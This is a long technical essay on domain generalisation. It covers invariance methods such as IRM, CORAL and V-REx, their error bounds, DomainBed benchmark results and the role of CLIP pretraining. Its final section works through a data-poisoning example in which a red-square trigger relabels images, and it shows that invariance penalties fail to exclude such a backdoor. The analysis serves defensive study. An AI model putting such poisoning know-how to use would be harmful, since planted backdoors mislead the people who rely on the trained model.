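whenever d_JS(Y), the difference in class shares, is at least as large as d_JS(Z), the difference in features. The model predicts labels from Z, so its predicted class shares cannot differ between domains by more than Z does. If the true shares differ by more, some predictions must be wrong. Using a separate feature extractor for each domain doesn't avoid this.

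In the earlier example, camels made up 50% of the animals in domain A and 10% in domain B. With perfectly aligned features, the formula gives a minimum of 7.3% for the sum of the two domains' error rates. Comparing predicted with true shares, as before, gives a minimum of 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. For the reversed labels, where class shares are the same in both domains, it gives 0%, although the error rates add up to 100%.

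*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that combining invariant representations with low source error is "fundamentally flawed" when class proportions differ between domains. This criticism applies to marginal invariance but not to class-conditional alignment.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks with gradient reversal to transfer between digit datasets with different class shares. In all four tasks, accuracy on the new dataset rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theorem, but the digits also look different in each dataset, so class shares may not be the only cause.

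### Assumptions about an unseen domain

Ben-David's bound also holds for a domain with no available data, but nobody can then estimate how far that domain is from the training domains. Alignment can only bring the training domains closer to one another. A proof about domain generalisation must therefore assume something about how the new domain relates to the training domains. *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to do this.

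One is to treat domains as random draws from a larger pool, as the patients in a study might be a random sample of all patients. Wang, Bai and colleagues point out that it is hard to define a probability distribution over all possible data distributions. Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, nevertheless take this approach. They assume that the choice of test domains is independent of the choice of training domains. For a fixed classifier on Z, the chance that its error on a new domain exceeds its average over the whole pool by t or more is then at most

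(√(I(Z; D) / 2) + 2L*) / t

I(Z; D) is the mutual information between the features Z and the domain D. It is zero under marginal invariance across the pool. L* is the lowest average error that any classifier on Z can reach. If I(Z; D) is zero and L* is 1%, the chance that a new domain is at least 10 percentage points worse than average is at most 20%.

L* has the same role here as λ*. In Zhao's example, if S and T are equally likely, no classifier on z has an average error below 50%, so the formula gives a "probability" of at least 1. I(Z; D) also covers domains that supplied no training data, so Dong and colleagues use the training domains as a stand-in. They argue that training should match gradients as well as features across domains. Matching gradients makes the trained model depend less on which domains were sampled.

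*How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) studies how many randomly chosen domains a model must train on to do reasonably well on both seen and unseen ones. The number depends on a property of the problem that the paper calls the domain shattering dimension. In this framework, new domains come from the same pool as the training domains, so the result does not guarantee accuracy on kinds of domain missing from that pool.

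The other approach is to bound the error on every domain in some specified set, often the mixtures of the training domains. If one camera takes pictures only by day and another only by night, a camera that takes 60% of its pictures by day may be a mixture of the two. A thermal camera is not. Earlier bounds of this type, which Wang, Bai and colleagues review, add up four quantities:

- the weighted average error on the training domains
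- the distance from the new domain to the nearest mixture
- the largest distance between two training domains
- the difference between labelling rules.

Alignment reduces the distances between training domains. More varied training domains widen the range of mixtures, which can bring the new domain closer to one of those mixtures. But more varied domains are also further apart, which increases the distances that alignment is supposed to reduce.

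### How many domains IRM needs

The theorems so far concern matching distributions. IRM seeks predictive invariance instead, and Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed when it succeeds. They assume that each example arises as follows:

1. The label Y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise.
2. A set of d_c invariant features follows a bell curve with mean Yμ_c and variance σ_c², both the same in every domain.
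3. A set of d_e spurious features follows a bell curve with mean Yμ_e and variance σ_e², both of which depend on the domain e.
4. A function f combines all the features into the input X without losing information.

The learner has unlimited data from each of E training domains, so any failure comes from the objective rather than a shortage of examples.

When f and the learned representation are both linear and E is greater than d_e, IRM finds the best predictor that uses only invariant features, except in degenerate cases. If E is instead at most d_e, and the domains' mean vectors μ_e are linearly independent, then some representation that uses spurious features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects it.

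Suppose there are two spurious features, sand and brightness, each with variance 1. Their means are (1, 2) times Y in one training domain and (3, 1) times Y in the other. Each feature's relation to the label changes between the domains, but sand + 2 × brightness has a mean of 5Y in both, because 1 + 2 × 2 and 3 + 2 × 1 both equal 5. The same classifier on this combination is therefore best in both domains, so IRM's constraint doesn't exclude it. With equally common classes, the combination gives 98.7% accuracy in both. In a new domain with means of (−1, −2) times Y, its accuracy is 1.3%. A third training domain with means of (2, 2) times Y would have led the constraint to exclude the combination, since its mean there is 6Y.

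In general, a harmful combination must satisfy one linear equation for each training domain. The unknowns are its d_e weights and the strength of its relation to the label, which must be the same across domains. With d_e + 1 unknowns, d_e equations always leave a solution, but one more equation usually removes it. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor based only on spurious features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

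Each test on the PACS benchmark uses three training domains, so under this model IRM could handle at most two spurious dimensions. Real pictures probably have many more. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect that in complex data the number of spurious dimensions, d_e, is much larger than the number of training domains, E.

Other algorithms need fewer domains under similar assumptions. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that looks for the directions in which the class averages change between domains and discards them. This still takes d_e + 1 domains, but a version that uses variances and correlations needs only a constant number. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) extends the method based on averages to k classes and reduces the requirement to d_e / k, rounded up, plus 1. With 60 spurious dimensions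 and seven classes, that is 10 domains instead of 61. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) lets the correlations among spurious features vary more freely between domains, and is designed to need a number of domains that grows only logarithmically with d_e. The limit of d_e is therefore specific to what IRM compares. These results still depend on a linear relation between the features and the input.

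### The failure with non-linear features

When f can be non-linear, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks almost ideal in training but behaves like ordinary training elsewhere:

1. For each training domain, mark out regions of the spurious features that contain nearly all of its examples.
2. For inputs inside these regions, output only the invariant features.
3. For all other inputs, output the spurious features as well.
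4. Apply the classifier that ordinary training would have found.

With 100 spurious dimensions of variance 1 and a suitable choice of regions, at most about four training examples in a million fall outside them. The IRMv1 penalty is tiny because it shrinks with the square of that fraction. But if a new domain's spurious means are far enough from those of the training domains, nearly all its examples fall outside the regions, and the predictor uses the spurious features. If the relation between these features and the label is also strongly reversed in the new domain, the error rate is above about 97%. Similar results hold for V-REx and several other alternatives to IRM.

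The theorem proves that this predictor exists and that its IRMv1 penalty is very close to the ideal predictor's, but not that training a real network would produce it. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that IRM can avoid the failure if the training domains cover the range of possible new domains, but they would expect ordinary training to do just as well in that case.

### Invariance combined with diversity

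In 2026, Wang, Bai and colleagues derived a bound in which alignment and more varied training data reduce different terms. They sort the features in Z into three groups. Truly invariant features have the same distribution in all training domains and every possible new domain. Spuriously invariant features have the same distribution in all training domains but a different one in some new domain. Varying features differ between training domains. A red square stamped on 1% of the pictures in every training domain would be spuriously invariant, because a clean new domain would not contain it.

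The error on a new domain T is then at most

Σ_s π_s ε_s(h) + (L/3) × (gap + spread + B × reliance) + L × rule difference

The weights π_s add up to 1, and L is a constant that depends on the loss function. "Spread" is the largest distance between two training domains in their varying features. "Gap" is the distance from the distribution of those features in T to the nearest distribution in a set built around the training domains. B measures how much the distribution of spuriously invariant features changes in T, and "reliance" measures how strongly a classifier could respond to them. "Rule difference" measures how much the labelling rules differ between T and the training domains.

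Exact alignment reduces both the gap and the spread to zero. Data augmentation can reduce reliance, for instance by mixing the visual styles of pictures from different domains. If the new pictures make a spuriously invariant feature vary, alignment can then remove it. Augmentation that changes only features that already vary does not reduce reliance and may increase the spread.

The bound assumes that there are two classes and that truly invariant features fully determine every label, without noise. This avoids the objection about class shares without answering it, because if all domains share a labelling rule, such features can exist only when class shares are the same in every domain. In Zhao's example of reversed labels, the difference between labelling rules is at its maximum, so the bound permits any error rate. Wang, Bai and colleagues note that most applications assume this difference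 is zero.

Their illustration has a similar problem. All the cats are black and all the dogs white in the training pictures, and the colours are swapped in the new domain. They describe colour as spuriously invariant, but their definition depends only on how often a feature occurs, not on what it predicts. If cats and dogs are equally common, half the animals are black in every domain, so the definition makes colour truly invariant.

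The non-linear objection also remains. After exact alignment, every feature matches across the training domains, but some may still differ in a new one. These features have only moved from the varying group to the spuriously invariant group. For example, the output of Rosenfeld's construction is nearly the same across the training domains but changes outside them. The reliance term would have to account for this, but it depends on the worst classifier in H rather than the trained one, and it can be infinite if feature values are unbounded.

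Wang, Bai and colleagues confirmed that alignment reduces the distance between training domains in practice. On three benchmarks, ordinary training left the estimated distance at its maximum. An optimal-transport penalty lowered it, but IRMv1 did not, as expected, since IRMv1 compares classifiers rather than distributions. Combining alignment with style mixing usually gave a smaller gap between training and test error than either did alone. But when photographs were the unseen domain in PACS, alignment made the gap larger.

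### Small samples

Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, considers training on E domains with only N examples each, using a penalty on the classifier's complexity. For losses between 0 and 1, the stated result is that, with probability 1 − δ,

error on new domains − training error ≤ β √(ln(1/δ) / 2EN) + 2√2 × average distance

The stability β is the most that the classifier's average training loss can change when one training domain is replaced. A stronger complexity penalty is supposed to reduce β. The average distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance between training and new domains, here on a scale from 0 to 0.83. Once it exceeds 0.35, the bound allows any error rate. Zheng accepts that nothing can be done about this term without data from the new domains, so the result does not solve the problem with Ben-David's distance.

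The other term is wrong as stated, because the proof rescales an average loss as if it were a total. Suppose 100 domains supply one example each, and a classifier has a 50% chance of being wrong on each example. Then β is 0.01, and the formula implies with 95% confidence that the true error is at most 0.12 percentage points above the training error. But the average of 100 such outcomes has a standard deviation of 5 points. The paper therefore does not establish the guarantee in its title.

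Zheng's formula also depends on the total number of examples, EN, so one example from each of a great many domains would be enough to make the sampling term small. By contrast, *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) concludes that, under its criterion, the number of examples per domain cannot be arbitrarily small, even if the number of domains is unlimited. Theory before this paper typically assumed plenty of examples per domain, or even infinitely many.

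### Whether more domains leave too few features

Rosenfeld's linear theorem makes extra training domains look helpful, because each one rules out more combinations of spurious features. Nguyen and colleagues argue that extra domains can also rule out useful features. They analyse an objective that rewards information about the label and penalises departures from class-conditional invariance:

I(Z; Y) − λ Σ_(i<j) I(Z; D | Y, D ∈ {i, j})

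The sum has one penalty for each pair of domains, so three domains give three penalties and ten give 45. Adding a domain adds penalties and removes none, so it cannot raise the objective for any given representation. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that if the best representation satisfies every condition exactly, the information it carries about the label cannot rise either.

Adding a training domain cannot enlarge the set of features that are invariant across all training domains. The conclusion about information also requires the mix of classes to stay the same. If nearly all the animals in the first domains are cows, adding a domain with equal numbers of cows and camels makes the label harder to predict before any features are observed, so a perfect hump detector carries more information about the label than it did before.

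The theorem concerns information about the label in the training domains, not accuracy on an unseen one. In the coloured digits task, discarding colour lowers training accuracy somewhat but greatly improves test accuracy. Losing information helps if the lost features would have failed in the new domain. In Rosenfeld's model, some predictive features are guaranteed to be invariant everywhere, so the shrinking stops once only those are left. In Nguyen and colleagues' four-domain example, no feature is invariant everywhere, so nothing useful remains. Which case applies depends on the data, and the training domains alone are not enough to determine whether a feature shared by some of them will also work in a new one.

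Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect on rotated and coloured digits, dividing a fixed amount of training data among more and more domains. The table compares MESSI with CORAL at three alignment strengths.

| Method | Best accuracy at any number of domains | Accuracy with the most domains | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, weight 1 | 71.96% | 69.38% | 2.58 points |
| CORAL, weight 100 | 70.10% | 66.46% | 3.64 points |
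| CORAL, weight 500 | 67.69% | 59.78% | 7.91 points |
| MESSI | 75.31% | 73.45% | 1.86 points |

Stronger alignment led to a larger drop, as the shrinking argument predicts. But the total number of examples was fixed, so each domain had fewer examples as the number of domains grew, which made covariances harder to estimate. A heavily weighted penalty on noisy estimates could produce the same pattern. CORAL also aligns features without regard to class, while the theorem is about alignment within classes.

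## Benchmark comparisons with ordinary training

The proofs rest on assumptions that nobody can check from the training domains alone, so researchers test experimentally how much an invariance term helps on real images. They take labelled images from several domains, train on all the domains but one, and measure accuracy on the one left out. They repeat this until each domain has been left out once, then average the accuracies to get the method's score.

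Three of the usual datasets differ a lot in what changes between domains:

- PACS has 9,991 pictures in seven categories, including people, elephants and houses. Its domains are photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. A model tested on sketches has to recognise an elephant from its outline, without colour or skin texture.
- OfficeHome has 15,588 pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object, such as candles, bikes and clipboards. Its domains are art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs.
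- TerraIncognita has 24,788 camera-trap pictures of ten animal categories from four locations. They are all photographs, so the shift is in things like vegetation, lighting and camera angle.

Ordinary training with a standard network, ResNet-50, scored 84.7% on art, 80.8% on cartoons, 97.2% on photographs and 79.3% on sketches, averaging 85.5% on PACS. It scored only 46.1% on TerraIncognita. An "unseen" domain in these tests is one absent from the last stage of training, which matters when interpreting the photograph result. The model tested on photographs had trained only on PACS art, cartoons and sketches, but it started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million images that are mostly photographs.

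### DomainBed

These scores come from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced a shared test called DomainBed. Earlier papers had used different networks, data augmentation and ways of choosing settings, so a new method could score higher for reasons unrelated to its objective. The version published in 2021 compared fourteen training methods on seven datasets. These were the three above, VLCS (photographs from four older collections), DomainNet (a larger set that includes paintings, clip art and quick drawings), rotated digits and the coloured digits.

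For each method and each left-out domain, the procedure was:

1. Split every domain 80/20, keeping the larger part for training and final testing and the smaller part for choosing settings.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight λ.
3. Train a network with each combination.
4. Choose one of the 20 by a fixed rule.
5. Repeat everything three times with new random choices.

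This took 58,000 trained models in all. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three rules for step 4. Training-domain selection uses the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out pictures from the training domains. Leave-one-out selection hides each training domain in turn, picks the settings that do best on the hidden domains, and retrains on all the training domains. Test-domain selection uses pictures from the supposedly unseen domain, which is cheating in practice but gives an idea of what better selection could achieve.

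| Training method | Training-domain selection | Leave-one-out selection | Test-domain selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.1% | 63.4% | 67.7% |
| CORAL | 67.5% | 65.0% | 69.2% |
| IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ordinary training by more than one point. CORAL was an exception in their own results, beating it by 1.8 points under leave-one-out selection, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ordinary training at the 5% level. Most of IRM's deficit under training-domain selection comes from DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ordinary training scored 40.9%.

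Some of the earlier progress had come from comparisons with weak baselines. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised the average score for ordinary training by 3.7 points, even though two of the seven datasets in that average are digit datasets that use neither network. On the other five, the gain was about five points, several times CORAL's lead. Another explanation for the close scores is that many of the methods become nearly identical to ordinary training when λ is near zero, and a search over settings can pick such a λ.

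### Why the choice of settings can decide the ranking

On the coloured digits, ordinary training and IRM both scored about 52% under training-domain selection. Under test-domain selection, ordinary training scored 57.8% and IRM scored 67.7%. Each of the three domains took a turn as the unseen one, which is why ordinary training did so much better than its 17.1% on the reversed domain alone. IRM can therefore look no better than ordinary training, or clearly better, depending on which data are used to choose λ.

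When the unseen domain is the one with reversed colours, a small λ gives a model that relies on colour, and a large λ gives one that relies on shape. Colour predicts the label better than shape on held-out training pictures, so training-domain selection selects the small λ. Leave-one-out selection does the same, because it holds out the 80% domain and then the 90% domain, and colour works well in both. The advantage of the larger λ shows up only on pictures from the reversed domain. The search for settings can therefore select a model that relies on colour, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

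A defender against backdoors would have much the same problem when choosing λ. If 1% of the held-out pictures carry a trigger and the attacker's label, a backdoored model scores up to one percentage point higher on the full held-out set than an equally good model without the backdoor, so choosing λ by that accuracy favours the backdoored model.

Rankings can also change between runs of the same test. In the July 2020 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, IRM scored 69.2% under test-domain selection and ordinary training scored 68.9%. In the 2021 version, IRM was 1.8 points behind. About half of IRM's fall came from DomainNet, where its later score had a standard error of 5.1 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend treating a method as incomplete until it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

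### Scores in 2026

Chen and Seghouane report recent results for PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, again with ResNet-50. The table lists them alongside DomainBed's averages over the same four datasets under training-domain selection.

| Training method | DomainBed, 2021 | Chen and Seghouane, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.9% | 68.7% |
| CORAL | 70.3% | 66.9% |
| Adversarial training within classes | 67.9% | 68.9% |

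The score for ordinary training barely changed, while the two alignment methods swapped ranks. CORAL's largest drop was on TerraIncognita, from 47.6% to 41.6%. DomainBed searched 20 combinations of settings for every method and unseen domain, whereas Chen and Seghouane describe one fixed group of settings for each type of network. This difference in tuning may explain the reversal. Even if it doesn't, a lead of one or two points in a single paper is weak evidence that an invariance term helps.

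In the 2026 comparison, CPCANet had the highest average with ResNet-50, at 69.5%. CPCANet is Chen and Seghouane's earlier method for extracting directions of variation that all training domains share. Their newer version averaged 69.2%. These averages are 0.8 and 0.5 points higher than that of ordinary training, but both methods did worse than ordinary training on TerraIncognita.

The newer version's score rose from 69.2% to 77.2% with VMamba-B, a larger and more recent network. This gain also reflects twice as many training steps and a different optimiser. Chen and Seghouane give no score for ordinary training on VMamba-B, so how much the invariance term contributed is unknown. With DeiT-B, a transformer, the same method gained 8.5 points on OfficeHome but lost 3.7 on TerraIncognita, so a bigger network isn't always better.

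The best recent evidence for an invariance term is probably the 1.8-point gain on PACS that Nguyen and colleagues reported for MESSI, though uniform alignment made results worse in the same experiment.

### Weight averaging and pretrained features

Weight averaging has produced larger gains without comparing domains. It uses the mean of a network's weights over many training steps as the final model. The usual explanation is that the averaged weights lie in a flatter region, where the loss rises less when conditions change.

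Chen and Seghouane also list published ResNet-50 scores for two such methods. Over the same four datasets, SWAD averages about 72% and EoA, which combines several averaged models, about 73%. Both are well above the 68.9% for ordinary training in DomainBed. But MADG, an adversarial alignment method from 2023, has a published average of about 72.6%, so invariance also looks competitive on published figures. I would not rely on either comparison, because methods often score lower than their published results when someone else runs them. For example, one variant of IRM has a published score of 54.1% on TerraIncognita but scored 42.8% in the 2026 runs.

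A fairer test uses the same network for every method. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) trained one version of CLIP with many methods. CLIP learns from pictures and captions on the web, placing each picture's feature vector close to that of its caption. It can classify a picture without further training by checking whether the picture's vector is closer to that of "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a house".

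CLIP averaged 71.5% over five datasets (all of DomainBed's except the digits) with no further training. Ordinary training on the training domains lowered this to 65.5%, and CORAL to 65.0%. Simple weight averaging, which starts after an initial period of training, reached 73.6%. MIRO, which keeps the network's features close to those of the pretrained CLIP, reached 75.0%, and combining MIRO with weight averaging reached 77.7%.

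The combination is 12.2 points better than ordinary training but only 6.2 points better than CLIP without further training. About half of its advantage over ordinary training therefore comes from preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining. The invariance term contributed nothing here, but CORAL was the only invariance method in the comparison, and Teterwak and colleagues did not combine it with weight averaging.

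Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples*, found signs of the same damage when they plotted the features of PACS pictures, with art as the unseen domain. In the pretrained network, pictures of the same class were scattered but still connected across seen and unseen domains. After ordinary training, many pictures ended up in a central region where the classes were hard to tell apart. This is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot can distort distances, but it led them to a similar remedy of tying the trained network's features to the pretrained ones.

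### Whether pretraining has already covered the unseen domain

If the pretrained features matter this much, high scores may not reflect generalisation to new domains. CLIP's training data come from the web, which is full of sketches, cartoons and clip art. A model that labels PACS sketches correctly may have learned to do so from millions of other sketches.

Teterwak and colleagues tested two versions of this idea. The first is that a model does well on a test picture if the pretraining data contain a similar-looking picture. They found the closest match to each test picture among 400 million pretraining images, but the similarity predicted accuracy only weakly. The second is that a model does well on a picture if pretraining connected it well with its label. They measured this by the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the vector for its correct label, before any further training.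 This score predicted final accuracy much better.

They then split the test pictures at a score of 0.21. They dropped pictures scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and the few above 0.4, which often had the label written in them.

| Training method | Pictures CLIP had learned well | Pictures CLIP had learned poorly |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| Ordinary training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
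| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% |
| Weight averaging | 79.8% | 53.0% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

Every method did far worse on the poorly learned pictures, partly because these pictures are harder. Teterwak and colleagues found that the labelled object tends to be smaller in them, and even a model trained on the test domain got almost a quarter of them wrong. But difficulty explains only part of the drop, because the gap between the best method and that model also grew, from 6.9 to 18.6 points.

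The split sorts pictures by how well CLIP had learned them, whatever the reason. It therefore can't establish that the pretraining data contained the test domain, or that this accounted for the difference. Testing that would require removing the domain from the pretraining data and training again.

In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) separated natural images from "renditions", meaning drawings, paintings, sketches and other images with flat or simplified textures. They removed duplicates from the LAION-400M collection of web images, which left about 200 million. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of those labels to train classifiers to sort the rest. They set the classifiers' thresholds so that 98% of accepted validation images were correct. This gave 57 million natural images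 and 16 million renditions, and they left out the uncertain remainder. They cleaned the test sets in the same way, then trained CLIP from scratch on equal-sized datasets with different mixtures of natural images and renditions.

| 57 million pretraining images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
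| Random sample of the web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Removing renditions from pretraining cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but hardly changed accuracy on natural images. From 4 million to 57 million training images, accuracy on most rendition test sets stayed at around 0.4 times that of a model trained on an equal number of random web images, so more photographs did not close the gap. The true effect could be slightly larger, since the "natural" images were identified with 98% precision and about a million of them may be something else.

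An earlier study by Mayilvahanan and others, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), had suggested the opposite. It removed only the training images that closely resembled test images, and accuracy fell by a modest 10.8% in relative terms on one set of sketches and 4.8% on a broader set of renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues later found that at least 6.4% of the images in the pruned collection, more than ten million, were still renditions, so the pruning had not removed the test domain from the training data.

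I find this convincing for CLIP and drawn images. It applies less to DomainBed's ResNet-50, because ImageNet contains few renditions. They make up at least 0.4% of its images by the strict classifiers and about 1.2% by looser ones. The network's 79.3% accuracy on PACS sketches is probably due more to the art and cartoons it trained on.

Pretraining also doesn't fully explain why invariance terms add so little, since ordinary training starts from the same network. The pretrained features might already handle the shift, leaving less for invariance terms to improve. CORAL should then help most on the pictures that CLIP had learned poorly, but there it was 1.2 points behind ordinary training. A more direct test would compare invariance methods with ordinary training on a network pretrained without renditions, but neither Teterwak and colleagues nor Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran one.

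### Whether the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift

Defenders of invariance can reasonably reply that methods such as IRM have little to remove in PACS. These methods are meant to remove features whose relation to the label changes between domains. A sketch of an elephant looks different from a photograph of one, but being a sketch doesn't make a picture more likely to show an elephant, at least if the classes are similarly common in each domain.

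Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz made much the same observation in the 2020 version of *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, writing that in every dataset except the coloured digits, the domain changes the images but probably carries no information about the true relation between image and label. They also questioned whether most of the datasets were realistic, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons could label some cartoons.

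*Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) notes that domain-specific features do not correlate with the classes in the usual domain generalisation datasets. *Spawrious* (2023) finds the same problem in DomainBed and some later benchmarks. In one of these, WILDS-FMOW, class shares differ between Africa and other regions, but the test images differ from the training images in being several years newer, so the test never reverses the correlation. Other datasets contain spurious features but have no unseen domain. The coloured digits have both, but *Spawrious* considers them too simple to represent the complicated backgrounds of real photographs.

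The reply is strongest for PACS and OfficeHome and less clear for TerraIncognita. Yeom and colleagues use the abundance of species in different habitats as an example of class shares that vary between domains. If bobcats are common at one camera and rare at another, the scenery at the first camera predicts "bobcat" in the pooled training data, much as grass predicts "cow". Invariance methods have no consistent advantage on TerraIncognita, although this correlation might lead us to expect one. In DomainBed, CORAL and IRM were each 1.5 points ahead of ordinary training, whose standard error was 1.8 points. In the 2026 runs, CORAL was 7.4 points behind and a variant of IRM was 6.2 points behind.

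A better test plants a spurious feature, so the shift is certain to be of the right kind. The coloured digits do this, and IRM had a clear advantage there only when the settings were chosen using data from the test domain. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) did the same with medical data, planting features that predicted the label in training and reversing the relation in the test domain. Domain generalisation methods sometimes beat ordinary training, but the gains were limited and became significant only when the planted correlation was extreme. In those cases, ordinary training relied entirely on the planted feature and did worse than chance in the test domain. The domain generalisation methods still fell well short of a model trained on the same data without the planted feature.

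IRM's defenders are right that most benchmarks test it poorly, but the more suitable tests have produced only modest support for it. These tests also differ from the backdoor case, where the trigger is perfectly correlated with its target label but rare, so a backdoored model can perform well on every test described here.

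## Whether invariance conditions exclude a backdoor trigger

A small worked example can test the invariance conditions on a trigger directly. It is a derivation, not a published result.

Two domains, 1 and 2, hold 10,000 images each, with 1,000 images in each of ten classes. To poison a domain, an attacker stamps a red square on 100 images from the nine classes other than class 0 and relabels them class 0. The domain then has 1,100 images labelled 0, of which 1,000 really belong to that class. The attacker always poisons domain 1, and the three cases differ only in domain 2:

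- Case A: the attacker poisons domain 2 in the same way.
- Case B: domain 2 is clean and contains no red squares.
- Case C: domain 2 has 100 images with the red square, again from the other nine classes, but with their true labels.

The columns below correspond to marginal, class-conditional and predictive invariance. Each cell gives the figure for domain 1, then for domain 2.

| Case | Images with the trigger | Images labelled 0 that have the trigger | Triggered images labelled 0 |
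|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1%, 1% | 9.1%, 9.1% | 100%, 100% |
| B | 1%, 0% | 9.1%, 0% | 100%, no such images |
| C | 1%, 1% | 9.1%, 0% | 100%, 0% |

Suppose an object model recognises every object but cannot detect the square, a trigger model recognises both, and each outputs the probabilities that best fit the pooled data. A few images from the nine classes have label 0, and the object model cannot distinguish them from the rest, so it gives every image from those classes a small probability of label 0, 1.1% in Case A and 0.6% in Cases B and C. The trigger model fits every label in Cases A and B. In Case C, half the triggered images have label 0 and half have their true label, so the trigger model gives these two labels equal probability on each triggered image.

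| Case | Model | Average log loss in domains 1, 2 | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Object | 0.055, 0.055 | 0 | 0 |
| A | Trigger | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Object | 0.057, 0.005 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 |
| B | Trigger | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Object | 0.057, 0.005 | 0.0013 | 0.0007 |
| C | Trigger | 0.007, 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

In all three cases the trigger model has a lower total loss than the object model, and its penalties are never higher, so no choice of λ or β can make the object model score better under either method.

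### Case A: poison in both domains

The trigger meets all three invariance conditions, so by definition it is an invariant feature. The objects meet them too, because 1.1% of the images from the other nine classes have label 0 in both domains. Neither the trigger model nor the object model incurs a penalty, so training favours the one with the lower classification loss, which is the trigger model.

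A defender who splits one poisoned dataset at random is also in Case A. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random subsets of a large dataset are not diverse domains, since both follow the same distribution.

### Case B: poison in one domain

Triggered images occur only in domain 1, so there are no triggered images in domain 2 to compare them with. On all other images, the trigger model predicts correctly in both domains. It therefore satisfies IRM's full constraint, not just the IRMv1 approximation. Applying the constraint strictly rules out the object model, which the defender wants, because 1.1% of the images from the other classes have label 0 in domain 1 and none do in domain 2.

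V-REx has the same problem, because it also penalises differences in loss that come from noise. Here the noise is the attacker's 100 false labels, which raise the object model's loss in domain 1 only.

Marginal alignment opposes the trigger only weakly. The objects have the same distribution in both domains, so a discriminator that receives only object features is right 50% of the time. If it also receives the trigger, it can assign the 100 triggered images to domain 1 and guess domain 2 for the other 19,900. It is then right on 10,100 of the 20,000 images, or 50.5%. Real domains differ in many other ways, and a discriminator could easily miss such a small clue.

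The trigger lowers the discriminator's average log loss by 0.0035 and the label predictor's by 0.031. With gradient reversal, using the trigger therefore lowers the feature extractor's overall loss unless λ exceeds about 9. A network can weaken the domain signal further by giving triggered images the same features as genuine class 0 images. The only remaining difference is that these features are slightly more common in domain 1. The discriminator's accuracy is still 50.5%, but its loss falls by only 0.00013, so λ would have to exceed about 230.

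Class-conditional alignment receives a stronger signal. Among images labelled 0, 9.1% have the trigger in domain 1 and none do in domain 2. Given equal numbers of these images from each domain, a discriminator can identify the domain with 54.5% accuracy. However, this signal doesn't specifically penalise the trigger. The 100 relabelled images still show dogs and horses, so a discriminator can reach 54.5% from the objects alone, and discarding the trigger wouldn't lower its accuracy. The network can remove the difference by giving triggered images exactly the same features as genuine class 0 images. The features then match perfectly across domains within every class, and the network has a complete backdoor.

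### Case C: triggered images with their true labels

In Case C, inputs with the trigger always have label 0 in domain 1 and never have it in domain 2, which breaks predictive invariance. Liu and colleagues describe this situation when they contrast the poisoned data with the real world.

The objects also violate the condition slightly, again by 1.1% against 0%. No representation can meet it exactly. The inputs have the same distribution in both domains, so any features computed from them do too. If the labels also had the same relation to those features, label 0 would be equally common in both domains, but it makes up 11% of domain 1 and 10% of domain 2. A useful method must therefore tolerate small violations while penalising large ones. The trigger model's violation is 90 times as large as the object model's, measured by the average squared difference between domains in the probability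 of label 0.

IRMv1 does not detect this difference because its penalty only measures the effect of scaling a model's outputs. On a triggered image, the trigger model gives label 0 and the true class equal scores, and scaling leaves them equal. The penalty is therefore zero, even though the best classifier for triggered images differs completely between domains. V-REx does not detect the difference either, because the losses are equal across domains.

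Small samples make IRM even less reliable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* describes IRM as extremely fragile to sampling, and *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) found that with too little data per domain, the IRMv1 penalty could be close to zero for a non-invariant predictor. A trigger that appears on 100 images per domain gives a method very little data.

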